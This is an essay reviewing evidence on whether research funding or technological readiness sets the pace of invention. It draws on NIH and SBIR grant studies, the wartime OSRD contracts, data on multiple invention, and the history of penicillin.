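The windfalls are weaker evidence about technologies that have stalled. They funded applications that scientists had already written and a committee had placed near the cutoff, so the people and ideas existed. Because the money was unexpected, the study can't show whether a bigger budget announced in advance would draw new scientists into a field.

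In 2025 Azoulay, Clancy, Sampat and a fourth economist studied what would have been lost if the NIH's budget had been smaller. They used review scores to find the lowest-ranked 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007, then looked for later drugs linked to them (Clancy, *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*). Of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, 51.4% had a patent that cited at least one study supported by those grants (MIT News, *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*).

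That figure depends heavily on what counts as a link. A patent may cite a paper that its inventors could have done without, and if a drug's patents cite many NIH studies, at least one will probably be from the bottom 40% by chance. When the economists counted only drugs for which at least a quarter of the citations were to such research, the share fell to 11.7%. Only 14 drugs, or 2.5%, had a direct link to one of these grants. But the study leaves out longer chains, in which NIH research led to further research that led to a drug. It also can't show how much of the work other funders would have paid for.

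### The wartime research contracts

The Second World War increased government research funding in the United States far more than a few extra grants would. Before the war, the government had funded little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 money. The work included radar, the atomic bomb and the mass production of penicillin. At the peak, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

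In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat tested whether the effects outlasted the war. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. They calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD-funded work, and compared this with the cluster's patenting from 1930 to 1970.

Before the war, clusters that later had a larger OSRD share grew no faster than the rest. Their patenting jumped during the war, then fell back, and then rose for decades. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents, after allowing for pre-war differences. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT had its radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, returned to their old level, and by 1965 had reached more than ten times that level.

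This is closer to acceleration than anything in the NIH results, because the effect of a temporary burst of spending kept growing after the spending ended. Later government money doesn't seem to explain the growth, since the effect was similar in clusters where the government funded few patents after the war. The growth also didn't come mainly from OSRD's own contractors or from patents that cited wartime ones. New companies started patenting in these places, and existing companies moved work there.

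The office did not award contracts at random, so it might have chosen technologies that were about to advance quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects to win the war, with little thought for their commercial prospects, and that some of them, including microwave radar, had stalled. But they also say the office considered technical feasibility, because capable researchers were scarcer than money. Readiness therefore influenced where the money went.

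The whole effect came from counties that had been in the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s, and it was about twice as large in clusters with a leading university nearby. So even a huge increase in spending seems to have sped up invention mainly where there were already plenty of inventors.

Some of the growth may simply have moved from elsewhere, since patenting declined in clusters with only a little OSRD work. National figures are more encouraging. In the technologies the office had funded, American patenting pulled well ahead of foreign patenting after the war. (Part of that gap may reflect the damage the war did to Europe.)

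Other things changed along with the money. Researchers had an urgent reason to succeed, and Sampat describes how, in medicine, the office set priorities with the military and passed findings between research groups. The contracts are therefore good evidence of what a well-run emergency programme can do, but weaker evidence of what the same sum would do by itself.

### Small grants for energy companies

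Sabrina Howell's research on energy grants separates the effect of money from these other influences more cleanly. Under the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, the Department of Energy in 2013 offered companies up to $150,000 in Phase 1 for nine months of work to prove a concept. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million in Phase 2, paid over two years. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. The average competition has eleven applicants and fewer than two winners.

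*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compares companies ranked just above the Phase 1 cutoff with those just below it. Winning roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19% according to Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. Her 2019 report uses data on more than 4,500 applicants from 1995 to 2013 and gives the effects on growth and on patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them.

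| Outcome | Effect of Phase 1 | Effect of Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation-weighted patents | +250% | about +100% |
| Employees | +19% | none detected |
| Payroll | +29% | none detected |
| Revenue | +15% | none detected |
| Average wages | +11% | none detected |

The smaller grant achieved more on every measure. Taking the patent figures at face value, a $150,000 Phase 1 grant added 30 citation-weighted patents, a 250% increase on an average of 12. A $1 million Phase 2 grant added 20, so Phase 1 was about ten times as productive per dollar.

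Even this may overstate the benefit of Phase 2. Too few companies applied to each competition for Howell to compare those that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, so she compared all winners with all losers, and the winners may have been better companies to begin with. The effect on patents was also no longer statistically significant when she included companies that had won before.

NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her own research, offers an explanation for Phase 2's poor results. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and a disproportionate number of them had raised venture capital. They were put off by rules that barred Phase 2 companies from changing their business strategy or being more than half owned by investors. Many of the most promising companies had therefore left before the second competition. Its poor results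 suggest that private investors were often willing to pay for the next step after a successful first one, but they don't show that later-stage money is useless in general.

Phase 1 grants helped young companies most, and the effect on a company's patents fell by about 20% for each award it had already won. The grants also helped more when a company was short of money, as one would expect if funding was the obstacle. Howell thinks it unlikely that investors were merely treating the grant as a mark of quality.

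A National Academies review described her evidence for the programme's benefits as striking. Cohen (2026) argues that these energy awards can also stimulate innovation at other companies in related fields. If some losing applicants were among those companies, comparing winners with losers would understate the benefit.

However, the terms of a grant can matter as much as the amount. Howell and three colleagues ran a similar test on the US Air Force's version of the programme. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft, and winning had no measurable effect on patents, venture capital or the military's use of the technology. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need, and winning one of these increased all three. Open competitions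 attracted different companies, but even among companies that entered both kinds, winning an open one had a larger effect.

Howell and four colleagues studied what happened to researchers at 22 universities when federal funding fell. The researchers' chance of founding a high-tech company almost halved, and they published less, particularly basic research and highly cited work. But they became twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, partly because private funders, who had more reason to claim ownership of the results, provided money instead.

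This supports Nelson and Arrow, because private money did not pay for the same research that public money had. It is another reason to be wary of patents as a measure of progress.

### Ten research fields

The grant studies all measure the effect of extra money in fields that could already use it, where applicants had a proposal and usually a laboratory or a company. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment looked at an earlier stage, when a field may consist of a few enthusiasts and could still disappear.

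They studied ten academic fields, each trying to develop a particular technology, and asked when each became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and skilled people without relying on a small group of researchers or funders. For every year, usually from 1920 to 2020, they recorded whether each of 29 factors was present, such as early prototypes, a prestigious advocate or funding that tolerated failure.

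Eight of the fields became self-sustaining. The table gives the dates and the main reasons that Snodin and Kinniment suggest in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, which they describe as speculative.

| Field | Self-sustaining from | Main reasons suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Governments believed that a race had begun |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | Early computers, and a workshop that brought researchers together |
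| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | The first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | An algorithm with implications for security, then US government interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Better tools for working with DNA, US government money and two influential papers |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | One researcher's 20 years of persistence, and better tools |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | A way to avoid extreme inflammation |
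| Lab-grown meat | 2013 | Tissue engineering, a few believers and a public burger tasting |

The fields that became self-sustaining took a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work. Genetic circuits took 5 years and lab-grown meat took 63. The two remaining fields had gone 31 and 40 years without becoming self-sustaining. One was atomically precise manufacturing, which aims to build objects atom by atom. The other was Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme to prevent age-related decline.

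A field counted as having risk-tolerant funding if it received more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from sources that accepted a real chance of failure. All eight successful fields had such funding before they became self-sustaining, in some cases more than ten years before. The other two fields had also had it for a decade or more, but they lacked an early prototype, a device that does at least part of what the finished technology should do. Both also faced opposition from mainstream scientists, which none of the eight faced when they became self-sustaining.

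This suggests that funding is necessary but not sufficient. However, as Snodin himself notes, a field that can attract money from many sources will have money almost by definition, which weakens the evidence that funding is necessary. The earlier arrival of funding is more informative, but funding did not consistently come before practical work or prototypes, so in some fields early results may have attracted the money. All ten fields had funding at some point, so the study has no unfunded field to compare them with.

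Lab-grown meat comes closest to showing what a loss of funding might do. By 2010 the Dutch government, a major funder for many years, had recently cut its support, and Snodin thinks the field could still have faded into obscurity then. In 2013 the researcher Mark Post, with money from the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, presented a burger at a televised tasting. Private investment then grew substantially.

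The evidence that funding is not sufficient comes mainly from two fields. Snodin warns that he and Kinniment may have chosen them because they knew people interested in futurism and effective altruism, who tend to discuss very ambitious technologies. Scientists might be especially likely to oppose such technologies. The lack of a prototype may also just mean that the goal was still far away.

The way they collected the data is another weakness. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, relied heavily on Wikipedia and web searches, and often recorded a "no" when they couldn't find evidence for a factor. One person judged both the causes and the outcome for each field, Snodin for DNA nanotechnology and atomically precise manufacturing and Kinniment for the rest. *Overview*, their description of the method, says that choosing dates, such as the year a field became self-sustaining, took the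 most subjective judgement. A researcher could easily favour a year in which several factors had just appeared.

Snodin found a possible sign of this bias. The number of factors present in a given year matched the chosen date much better than the number a year earlier or later. Some of that difference could be real, since a single breakthrough can change several things at once. When he shifted the dates at random by a few years, the number of factors in the preceding year still predicted when fields became self-sustaining, though probably a little less well.

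The number of factors present in a field is the study's most useful predictor. Fields with fewer than 13 of the 29 factors were unlikely to become self-sustaining the next year, while those with more than 20 had a good chance. Snodin takes this as tentative evidence against the idea that a field usually needs just one well-aimed intervention, such as a grant. He also found that in five of the eight successful fields, relevant advances in fabrication came roughly 10 to 25 years beforehand, which suggests that research readiness mattered. A prestigious advocate, international competition and particular interest from governments were often absent.

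A field can also become self-sustaining without making fast technical progress. Fusion research met the test for being self-sustaining in 1955, but no commercial fusion power station followed in the next half-century. A yes-or-no record of funding does not distinguish $1 million a year from $1 billion. The two unsuccessful fields may have needed much more money to build a prototype, or they may have lacked knowledge that no amount of money could have produced at the time.

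## The view that readiness sets the pace

Risk-tolerant funders supported research on atomically precise manufacturing for a decade or more, but the researchers built no prototype. People who think readiness sets the pace would expect this while a prerequisite is missing. They would also expect somebody to build the technology fairly soon after the last prerequisite is in place, because plenty of capable people are usually looking for something new to make.

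### Several inventors at once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the patent office, Bell a few hours earlier. Such coincidences, which historians call multiple discoveries, are the oldest evidence for the readiness view. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 of them and argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever makes it. At least six men, for example, claimed to have applied electricity to railways independently. Kelly (2010) quotes the sociologists on this case: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

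If an invention depended on one exceptional mind, six people would be very unlikely to invent it independently at around the same time. Something all six could use must have become available shortly before, and the obvious candidate here is the electric motor.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 cases of multiple discovery. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery that only one person makes needs a special explanation. Often the explanation is that publication stops everyone else from looking. Merton pointed to Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who kept many of his findings to himself. Other people later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

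Cavendish kept results secret, which comes close to an experiment in removing a discoverer from history. Other scientists found the results anyway, but not always promptly. Cavendish had found Ohm's law by 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it in 1827, so even an inevitable discovery can come decades later than it might have.

Merton's own wording also allows for motivation. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he calls discoveries virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He adds that both social needs and developments within science can attract that attention.

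### How often it happens

A collection of cases of multiple invention doesn't show how common they are, because the collectors went looking for them. Potter (2025) instead took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an essay on his site Construction Physics, he checked whether anyone else had independently worked on each.

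He found other inventors in 105 cases (55%). In 72 cases (38%), more than one person succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. The share of inventions with several inventors changed little over the period and was roughly similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

The higher figure is generous because Potter included serious attempts that failed, and descriptions of devices that nobody built, as long as the mechanism could plausibly have worked. Some of these came decades before the successful version. Julius Lilienfeld, for instance, filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed for its own. This is hardly the kind of coincidence Ogburn and Thomas had in mind. But it may be better evidence for readiness, since Lilienfeld had the idea when the available materials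 were almost certainly too poor to make it work.

Ordinary discoveries are less likely to be simultaneous. Potter cites a review by Matt Clancy, who tentatively estimated that 2 to 3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade. Potter suspects that important problems attract more people. If so, the rate of multiple invention partly reflects how much people want a solution.

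Even a high rate of multiples need not mean that inventions are inevitable. Suppose that many people try for each possible invention, each with a small and independent chance of success. The number who succeed, k, then follows a Poisson distribution, which Merton's theory also assumed:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the average number of successful inventors per possible invention. If 38% of the inventions that people made had two or more inventors, λ would be about 0.9. The chance that nobody succeeds would then be e^(−0.9), so about 41% of possible inventions would have gone unmade in the period, even though all of them were ready.

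This model is too simple, however. It implies that only about one invention in 250 would have five or more inventors, which makes seven discoverers of stainless steel very surprising. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same problem in a much larger set of cases. They looked for scientific papers that had displaced the same earlier paper, using a measure called the disruption index:

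D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. If these are 90, 10 and 100, D is (90 − 10)/(90 + 10 + 100), or 0.4. A high value suggests that researchers no longer need the older work.

Li and colleagues selected 12,564 highly cited papers with a high D and grouped those that had displaced the same predecessor. Papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness. A few groups were far larger than a Poisson distribution would predict, and the same was true of Merton's list, of a later list of 1,434 cases and of a set of 880 cases from protein research.

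Some problems therefore attract many researchers, but citations can't show whether this is because a new tool has made the problem solvable or because the solution has become more valuable. Two papers that displace the same predecessor may also report different discoveries. Li and colleagues take their results as support for the view that breakthroughs are inevitable, but they accept that funding and infrastructure affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

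Their method could also miss some real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that if two papers announce the same breakthrough and one cites the other, that citation alone can move D from its maximum of 1 to its minimum of −1. They built another measure from the wider citation network and looked at the ten papers on which the two measures differed most. All ten involved simultaneous breakthroughs, but Kim, Kojaku and Ahn also count a breakthrough that the same authors published as two papers, which is not evidence of independent discovery.

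### Shared possibility or shared need

Inventors have the same customers as well as the same parts available to them, so on Schmookler's view a jump in demand could also lead several people to invent the same thing at once. Potter thinks both causes operate. Once people began to understand electricity, many of them thought of using it to send signals, drive machines or produce light. But inventors also worked on mine lamps because the existing ones started fires, which was an urgent problem.

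The telephone doesn't help decide between the two explanations. Bell and Gray had the same electrical parts available, and both had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted.

Cases in which only one of the causes changed are more useful. In the cotton famine, many British inventors turned to the same few machines at once. No new component or scientific discovery had appeared, so the shift was due to demand.

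The light bulb is a better case for readiness, because people had long wanted better light. Joseph Swan experimented with carbon filaments around 1860, but he couldn't get enough air out of the bulb and the filaments burned out. In 1865 the chemist Hermann Sprengel invented a much better vacuum pump. Swan returned to the problem in the 1870s, and he and Thomas Edison both patented bulbs in 1880. The pump probably wasn't the only missing part, since practical electric generators also arrived in the 1870s.

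Seven men found ways to make stainless steel in the early twentieth century. Potter lists it among the inventions that came from a shared problem, but rust had troubled people for thousands of years, so the problem can't explain the timing. A more likely reason is that Hans Goldschmidt developed a method of making nearly carbon-free chromium in the 1890s.

Demand can produce the prerequisite as well as the invention. If an army pays for a new alloy because it wants a new engine, the engine will follow soon after the alloy, but the army's demand caused both. It therefore matters why somebody developed the prerequisite. Alessandro Volta did not invent his battery of 1800 to send messages. In 1804 Francisco Salvá proposed a telegraph that used it, and Samuel Thomas von Sömmerring developed another in 1809. Since demand for telegraphs didn't produce the battery, the battery's invention helps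 explain why people started designing these telegraphs when they did.

### Knowledge as a cost

Nathan Rosenberg had already challenged Schmookler on this point before writing the critique of demand-pull with David Mowery. In *Science, Invention and Economic Growth*, Rosenberg (1974) argued that Schmookler had assumed that the supply of inventions is perfectly elastic and that their price is the same in all industries. In other words, every industry could buy as many inventions as it wanted at the same price. Rosenberg replied that the branches of science develop at different times, so inventions are not equally possible everywhere. The state of knowledge determines which demands inventors can meet and at what cost.

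Suppose two industries would each pay $10 million for a better process. One needs a mechanical change that engineers understand well, which would cost $2 million to develop. The other needs chemistry that nobody understands, and working it out would cost $500 million. Demand is equal, but only the first industry gets its invention. If a discovery then cuts the second industry's cost to $5 million, it will get its invention too, with no change in demand.

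Crawford treats technical possibility as all or nothing, whereas Rosenberg treats it as a matter of degree. Rosenberg's view fits Scherer's retest, in which Scherer could explain far more of the differences in patenting between industries once he accounted for how rich their technical knowledge was.

Rosenberg accepted that money and need could direct research. The 1976 reprint of his essay describes government agencies that had targeted particular problems, such as those in agriculture, with conspicuous success. But he objected to generalising from successes. Every successful invention met a demand that inventors were able to meet, so he thought one has to study failures to learn what the supply of knowledge contributes.

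Medicine before about 1850 offers many examples of strong demand failing to produce progress. Mokyr (1997), in *Induced Technical Innovation and Medical History*, used it to test whether demand is enough, because the wish to survive and avoid pain changes little over time and new epidemics kept making it more urgent. If demand were enough, medicine should have been among the first technologies to advance. Although engineers had transformed energy, materials and transport over the previous century, by Mokyr's account people in 1850 were little better at understanding, avoiding or curing disease than in the time of the Roman physician Galen.

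Most sick people had little money, but rich people died of the same infections, and no fee could buy them a cure. So there was demand for cures even if demand in Mowery and Rosenberg's sense requires the ability to pay.

Even the few early successes were hard to extend, because doctors didn't understand why they worked. Europeans began to use cinchona bark widely against malaria in the late seventeenth century, but they also gave it to people with other fevers, for which it did nothing. Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1798, and nobody conquered another disease in the same way for almost a century. In Mokyr's view, knowledge affects how well people can respond to a new need, so a lucky find may produce a single jump in progress instead of the series of improvements that follows when people understand why something works.

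### Science, parts and instruments

Scientific understanding is only one prerequisite, and it may exist decades before the others. Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, describes how an inventor who starts from a newly discovered effect still has to create working parts and supporting technologies. Each of these raises its own problems, and solving those may raise more, until the inventor reaches steps that people can physically carry out. A missing material at the end of this chain can delay the whole invention, as it probably did for Lilienfeld's transistor.

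This helps reconcile the readiness view with one of Schmookler's best results. In the records of important inventions, he found almost no clear case of a scientific discovery prompting the invention. That counts against the idea that new science usually triggers inventions, but much less against the possibility that inventors were waiting for new pumps, alloys and engines.

The boundary between science and technology is blurred, though. Brooks lists six ways science contributes to technology, and new ideas are only one. Science also trains people and supplies design tools, and instruments from research laboratories eventually reach industry. The light bulb's missing part, Sprengel's pump, was technological, but it began as laboratory equipment.

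### When inventions became possible

In 2026, in another Construction Physics essay, Potter returned to his list of 190 inventions to measure how long each had been possible before someone built it. He asked an AI model, Claude, to estimate the earliest date at which a skilled team could plausibly have succeeded and a later date at which success would have been straightforward. He got usable answers for 166 inventions. Marginal Revolution notes that he published the full prompt and all the output, so other people can check the reasoning for each invention.

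The Fleming valve, an early vacuum tube, shows what dating an invention involves. In 1883 Edison was experimenting with a light bulb that had an extra metal plate inside, and he found that current would cross the vacuum from the hot filament to the plate but not back. In 1904 John Ambrose Fleming used this "Edison effect" to detect radio signals. A radio wave produces a current in an aerial that changes direction too rapidly for an ordinary meter to register, and Fleming's valve let through only the half that flowed one way.

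Physically, the valve was little more than Edison's bulb connected to a radio receiver. The glass, the filament and the vacuum pump all existed by 1883, and the effect was already known. Building the valve didn't require a full explanation of the effect, which wasn't possible until at least 1897, when J. J. Thomson identified the electron. If 1883 is the earliest plausible date for the valve, it arrived 21 years later than it could have.

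But in 1883 there were no radio signals to detect. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi, whose company Fleming advised, made radio into a business in the following decade. Fleming's valve came less than ten years after that. For most of the 21 years, then, the valve had no obvious use. In the shorter period that followed, somebody still had to realize that the effect could be used to detect radio signals.

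Of the 166 inventions, 64% came within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, 18% came 50 to 100 years after it, and 18%, or about 30 inventions, came more than a century after it. 90% came within 50 years of the date when success would have been straightforward. When something held an invention back, it was more often missing technology than missing science, which fits Arthur's account and Schmookler's failure to find many scientific triggers.

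Waits were shorter after 1900, but research budgets and the number of trained engineers were also growing. Crawford would expect both to shorten waits, so the change doesn't clearly favour readiness. If they did, readiness set the earliest date for an invention and funding affected how soon afterwards it came.

Medical inventions had the longest delays, which complicates the use of medicine as the main example of readiness. Mokyr is surely right that doctors couldn't cure most infections without knowing what caused them. But Potter's result suggests that doctors were also slow to use what they already had.

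### How far to trust the dates

Potter asked when a team could have built a working example, which may be long before anyone could have built a useful one. For decades before Edison and Swan, inventors made light bulbs that worked but were impractical. If the wait is measured from when a crude device became possible to when a practical one appeared, it will include years when something needed for a useful device was still missing. Reinforced concrete, which Marginal Revolution lists among the inventions furthest behind their time, may be an example. The Romans had concrete and iron, but filling a wall with iron bars would have been very expensive.

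The dates are also estimates that Claude made with hindsight. Claude had information on how each invention worked and which approaches had failed, so it might underestimate how hard the problem looked beforehand. That would make the earliest dates too early and the waits too long. The opposite error is also possible, because histories of technology often describe a final prerequisite being met just before the breakthrough, and a model trained on them may mistake the most recent relevant development for the prerequisite. Asking historians to date some of the same inventions independently would give some idea of which error is larger.

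The list contains only successes, which is the fault Rosenberg warned about. An invention that has been possible for 300 years but never made would have the longest wait of all, and it can't appear. The list also ends around 1970. Suppose ten inventions became possible in 1930, with waits of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 years. Their average wait would be 50 years, but only the four with waits of 5 to 35 years would make the list, and their average is 20. Inventions that became possible after 1900 had the least time to show a long wait, so the cutoff may account for part of the apparent fall.

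Fifty years is also a generous limit for a short wait. The 38 years between the vacuum tube amplifier and ENIAC would count as short, although a war and heavy military spending may have ended that wait. And the waits cover only the time to the first working version, not how quickly the technology improved afterwards.

### Short waits and long ones

Even with these problems, the short waits are evidence for readiness. Most inventions seem to follow their prerequisites within a couple of generations, in fields with very different customers and sources of money. If expected payoff or funding alone decided the timing, many inventions should appear centuries after they became possible, whenever demand or money arrived. Potter's 2025 result also supports this view, because it shows that important inventions often had several people working on them, so losing one inventor or sponsor would often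 have caused only a delay.

But a short wait doesn't show that money and motivation were unimportant. They may have been present all along, as they probably were for better lighting. In that case, readiness decided the date because it was the last condition to be met. In a poorer society with fewer inventors, the same prerequisite might have gone unused for much longer.

The roughly 30 inventions that were delayed by more than a century need another explanation. The first stethoscope, made in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper, and doctors could have made one centuries earlier. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, but surgeons didn't start using it as an anaesthetic until the 1840s. Lack of need can't explain that delay either, since surgery without anaesthetic was agony.

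A defender of readiness could reply that doctors lacked the right way of thinking. For centuries they had blamed disease on an imbalance of four bodily fluids, so they had little reason to listen to a patient's lungs. This may partly explain why the stethoscope came late. However, anyone who counts the right frame of mind as a prerequisite can find one missing for every late invention, which makes readiness the circular explanation that dating the prerequisites was supposed to avoid.

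## Penicillin and mRNA vaccines: how far was money the missing piece?

Penicillin was another slow medical advance, but its delay lasted years rather than centuries, and we know what people were doing for most of that time. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it in a dish. Doctors first treated a seriously ill patient with purified penicillin in 1941. Vaccines made of messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein, took even longer. Researchers got mice to make proteins from injected mRNA in 1990, and the public first received mRNA vaccines in December 2020.

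People often say that a lack of money held back both penicillin and mRNA vaccines. The table gives the dates needed to check this. The dates for the last prerequisite involve the most judgement.

| | Penicillin | mRNA vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1928–29 | about 1990 |
| Last prerequisite | Way to extract and dry it, 1939–40 | Good carrier into cells, by about 2017 |
| Large sums of money | 1941–43 | Private from the 2010s, public in 2020 |
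| Acceleration | 1943–46 | 2020 |

### Why nobody used Fleming's discovery

Fleming grew the mould in broth and found that the liquid stopped several dangerous kinds of bacteria from growing. To make a drug, somebody had to separate the penicillin from the broth, but it broke down easily. Fleming's assistants gave up in 1930, as Understanding Animal Research recounts, and the eminent biochemist Harold Raistrick also failed. Fleming sent the mould to anyone who asked for it, but nobody made progress in isolating the drug for a decade, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017).

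Penicillin was chemically difficult to purify. In acid, it passes from water into a solvent such as ether and leaves many impurities behind. But acid also destroys it, and when Raistrick's group evaporated the ether, the penicillin stopped working. A team that Howard Florey assembled at Oxford University in 1939 avoided these losses. Norman Heatley kept the liquids cold and moved the penicillin out of the solvent into slightly alkaline water. Ernst Chain then freeze-dried the solution, turning the ice to vapour in a vacuum, which left a powder without heating. According to a biography of Fleming on Electric Scotland, freeze-drying had developed since Raistrick's attempt and was by then widely used to preserve blood plasma.

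So a prerequisite may have been missing in 1930. But Heatley's step needed only ordinary chemicals. *It looks like a miracle*, from the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, describes the team's solutions as improvised, so a persistent chemist might have found them earlier.

On 25 May 1940 the team infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By morning only the four treated mice were alive. The first patient, an Oxford policeman, improved within a day of treatment in February 1941, but the penicillin ran out and he died. Jain recounts in *A Case Study in Scientific Coordination* that by that spring the team had treated five patients whose infections had not responded to other drugs, and three survived.

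This work was cheap. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the Rockefeller Foundation gave Florey's research about half a million dollars in today's money over several years from 1936. That is around a third of the average grant in the NIH study by Azoulay and colleagues.

### Mistaken beliefs

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, largely blames the ten-year delay on scepticism, misunderstanding and disagreement about penicillin's chemistry and medical value. Fleming insisted penicillin was suitable only for infections on the body's surface. Many doctors also doubted that a chemical could kill bacteria inside a patient without poisoning the patient. Paul Ehrlich's syphilis drug of 1910 had done this, but researchers searched for another twenty years and found almost no other drugs that could.

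In the 1930s the German bacteriologist Gerhard Domagk found that a chemical made from dyes cured infected animals, and by 1937 several related "sulfa drugs" were on sale. *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin* describes how this ended the old pessimism of Florey and many others. The approach of war gave Florey another reason to look for better drugs, because infected wounds killed more soldiers than the immediate damage from shells and bullets did.

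The timing fits Korzekwa's explanation well. Sulfa drugs showed that a drug of this kind was possible, though they contributed nothing to the method of making penicillin. The Oxford team had its result in mice about a year after starting serious work.

However, Korzekwa offers his patterns as suggestions and gives about even odds that at least one of them is mostly wrong. Beliefs also can't explain why Raistrick failed, since he tried to purify penicillin and lost it in the process, though they better explain why so few chemists tried after him.

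Mistaken beliefs about a project's chance of success affect progress by changing its expected payoff. Suppose a cure would be worth $100 million to its maker. Someone who thinks a project has a 1% chance of producing it should spend at most $1 million, while someone who thinks the chance is 20% could spend up to $20 million. A cure for blood poisoning was just as valuable in 1930 as in 1939, but by 1939 people thought they were more likely to find one.

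### From flasks to tanks

At Oxford, producing a gram of penicillin powder took 300 flasks of mould. British drug companies were too busy with war work to take over production, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States in June 1941. Heatley stayed at an agricultural laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, while Florey visited companies and officials.

The Peoria laboratory had plenty of corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch. Adding it to the broth raised the yield about tenfold. The researchers also looked for better moulds. Only one other strain in a collection of 1,000 made any penicillin, but a rotting cantaloupe from a local market carried a strain that made six times as much as Fleming's.

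The largest change was deep-tank fermentation. The mould needs oxygen and naturally grows on the surface of a liquid, so making more penicillin meant using more flasks. Engineers instead pumped sterile air through large tanks of liquid, which they stirred and cooled, so that the mould grew throughout the liquid. A 10,000-gallon tank holds as much liquid as about 38,000 one-litre flasks.

None of this required a scientific discovery. Researchers found the improved broth and mould by trial and searching, and the tanks were a hard engineering problem for companies that already knew about fermentation. In December 1943, Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* explained that nobody could synthesise penicillin because chemists still didn't know its composition. Hundreds of British and American chemists worked on synthesis during the war, but they didn't find a practical way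 to make penicillin without mould, and the first complete synthesis came only in 1957. The war motivated both approaches, and they shared many sponsors. Money rapidly improved fermentation, which needed engineering, but did much less for synthesis, which needed new chemistry.

American public money arrived in stages. In late 1941 the medical branch of the OSRD, the wartime research office, persuaded four drug companies to study production and share their results through the branch. In May 1943 the War Production Board gave penicillin the highest priority for scarce materials, and within about a year there were 21 new plants, which cost $20 million. The Army also provided a market by agreeing in spring 1943 to buy 150 million units a week, according to HistoryNet. Jain puts the pilot plants' output for the whole of May at only 60 million units.

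The annual figures below come from the Bangladesh Post. HistoryNet's figures differ slightly for 1944 and 1945. The last column uses Jain's estimate that an average patient needed about a million units.

| Year | US output, billion units | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | 6,800 | 6.8 million |
| 1949 | 133,229 | 133 million |

Some of this growth came from building more plants, so price is a better measure of improvement. The USDA Agricultural Research Service describes penicillin as nearly priceless in 1940. A dose cost $20 by July 1943 and 55 cents by 1946, a fall of about 97%.

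### What earlier money could have bought

Vannevar Bush, who ran the OSRD, later wrote that penicillin could have been available ten years earlier "had there been ample effort". He had organised that kind of effort himself, so he had an obvious reason to think well of it, but the case of a Dutch company gives his view some support.

In 1943, under German occupation, the Netherlands Yeast and Spirit Factory in Delft began looking for penicillin with only Fleming's 1929 paper to guide it. It grew moulds from a Dutch collection in milk bottles, and between July 1944 and March 1945 it secretly produced a drug that turned out to be penicillin. A competent fermentation company could therefore make small amounts without a large budget. But its scientists needed a Swiss journal article on the Allies' methods to isolate the drug, so extraction was still the hard part.

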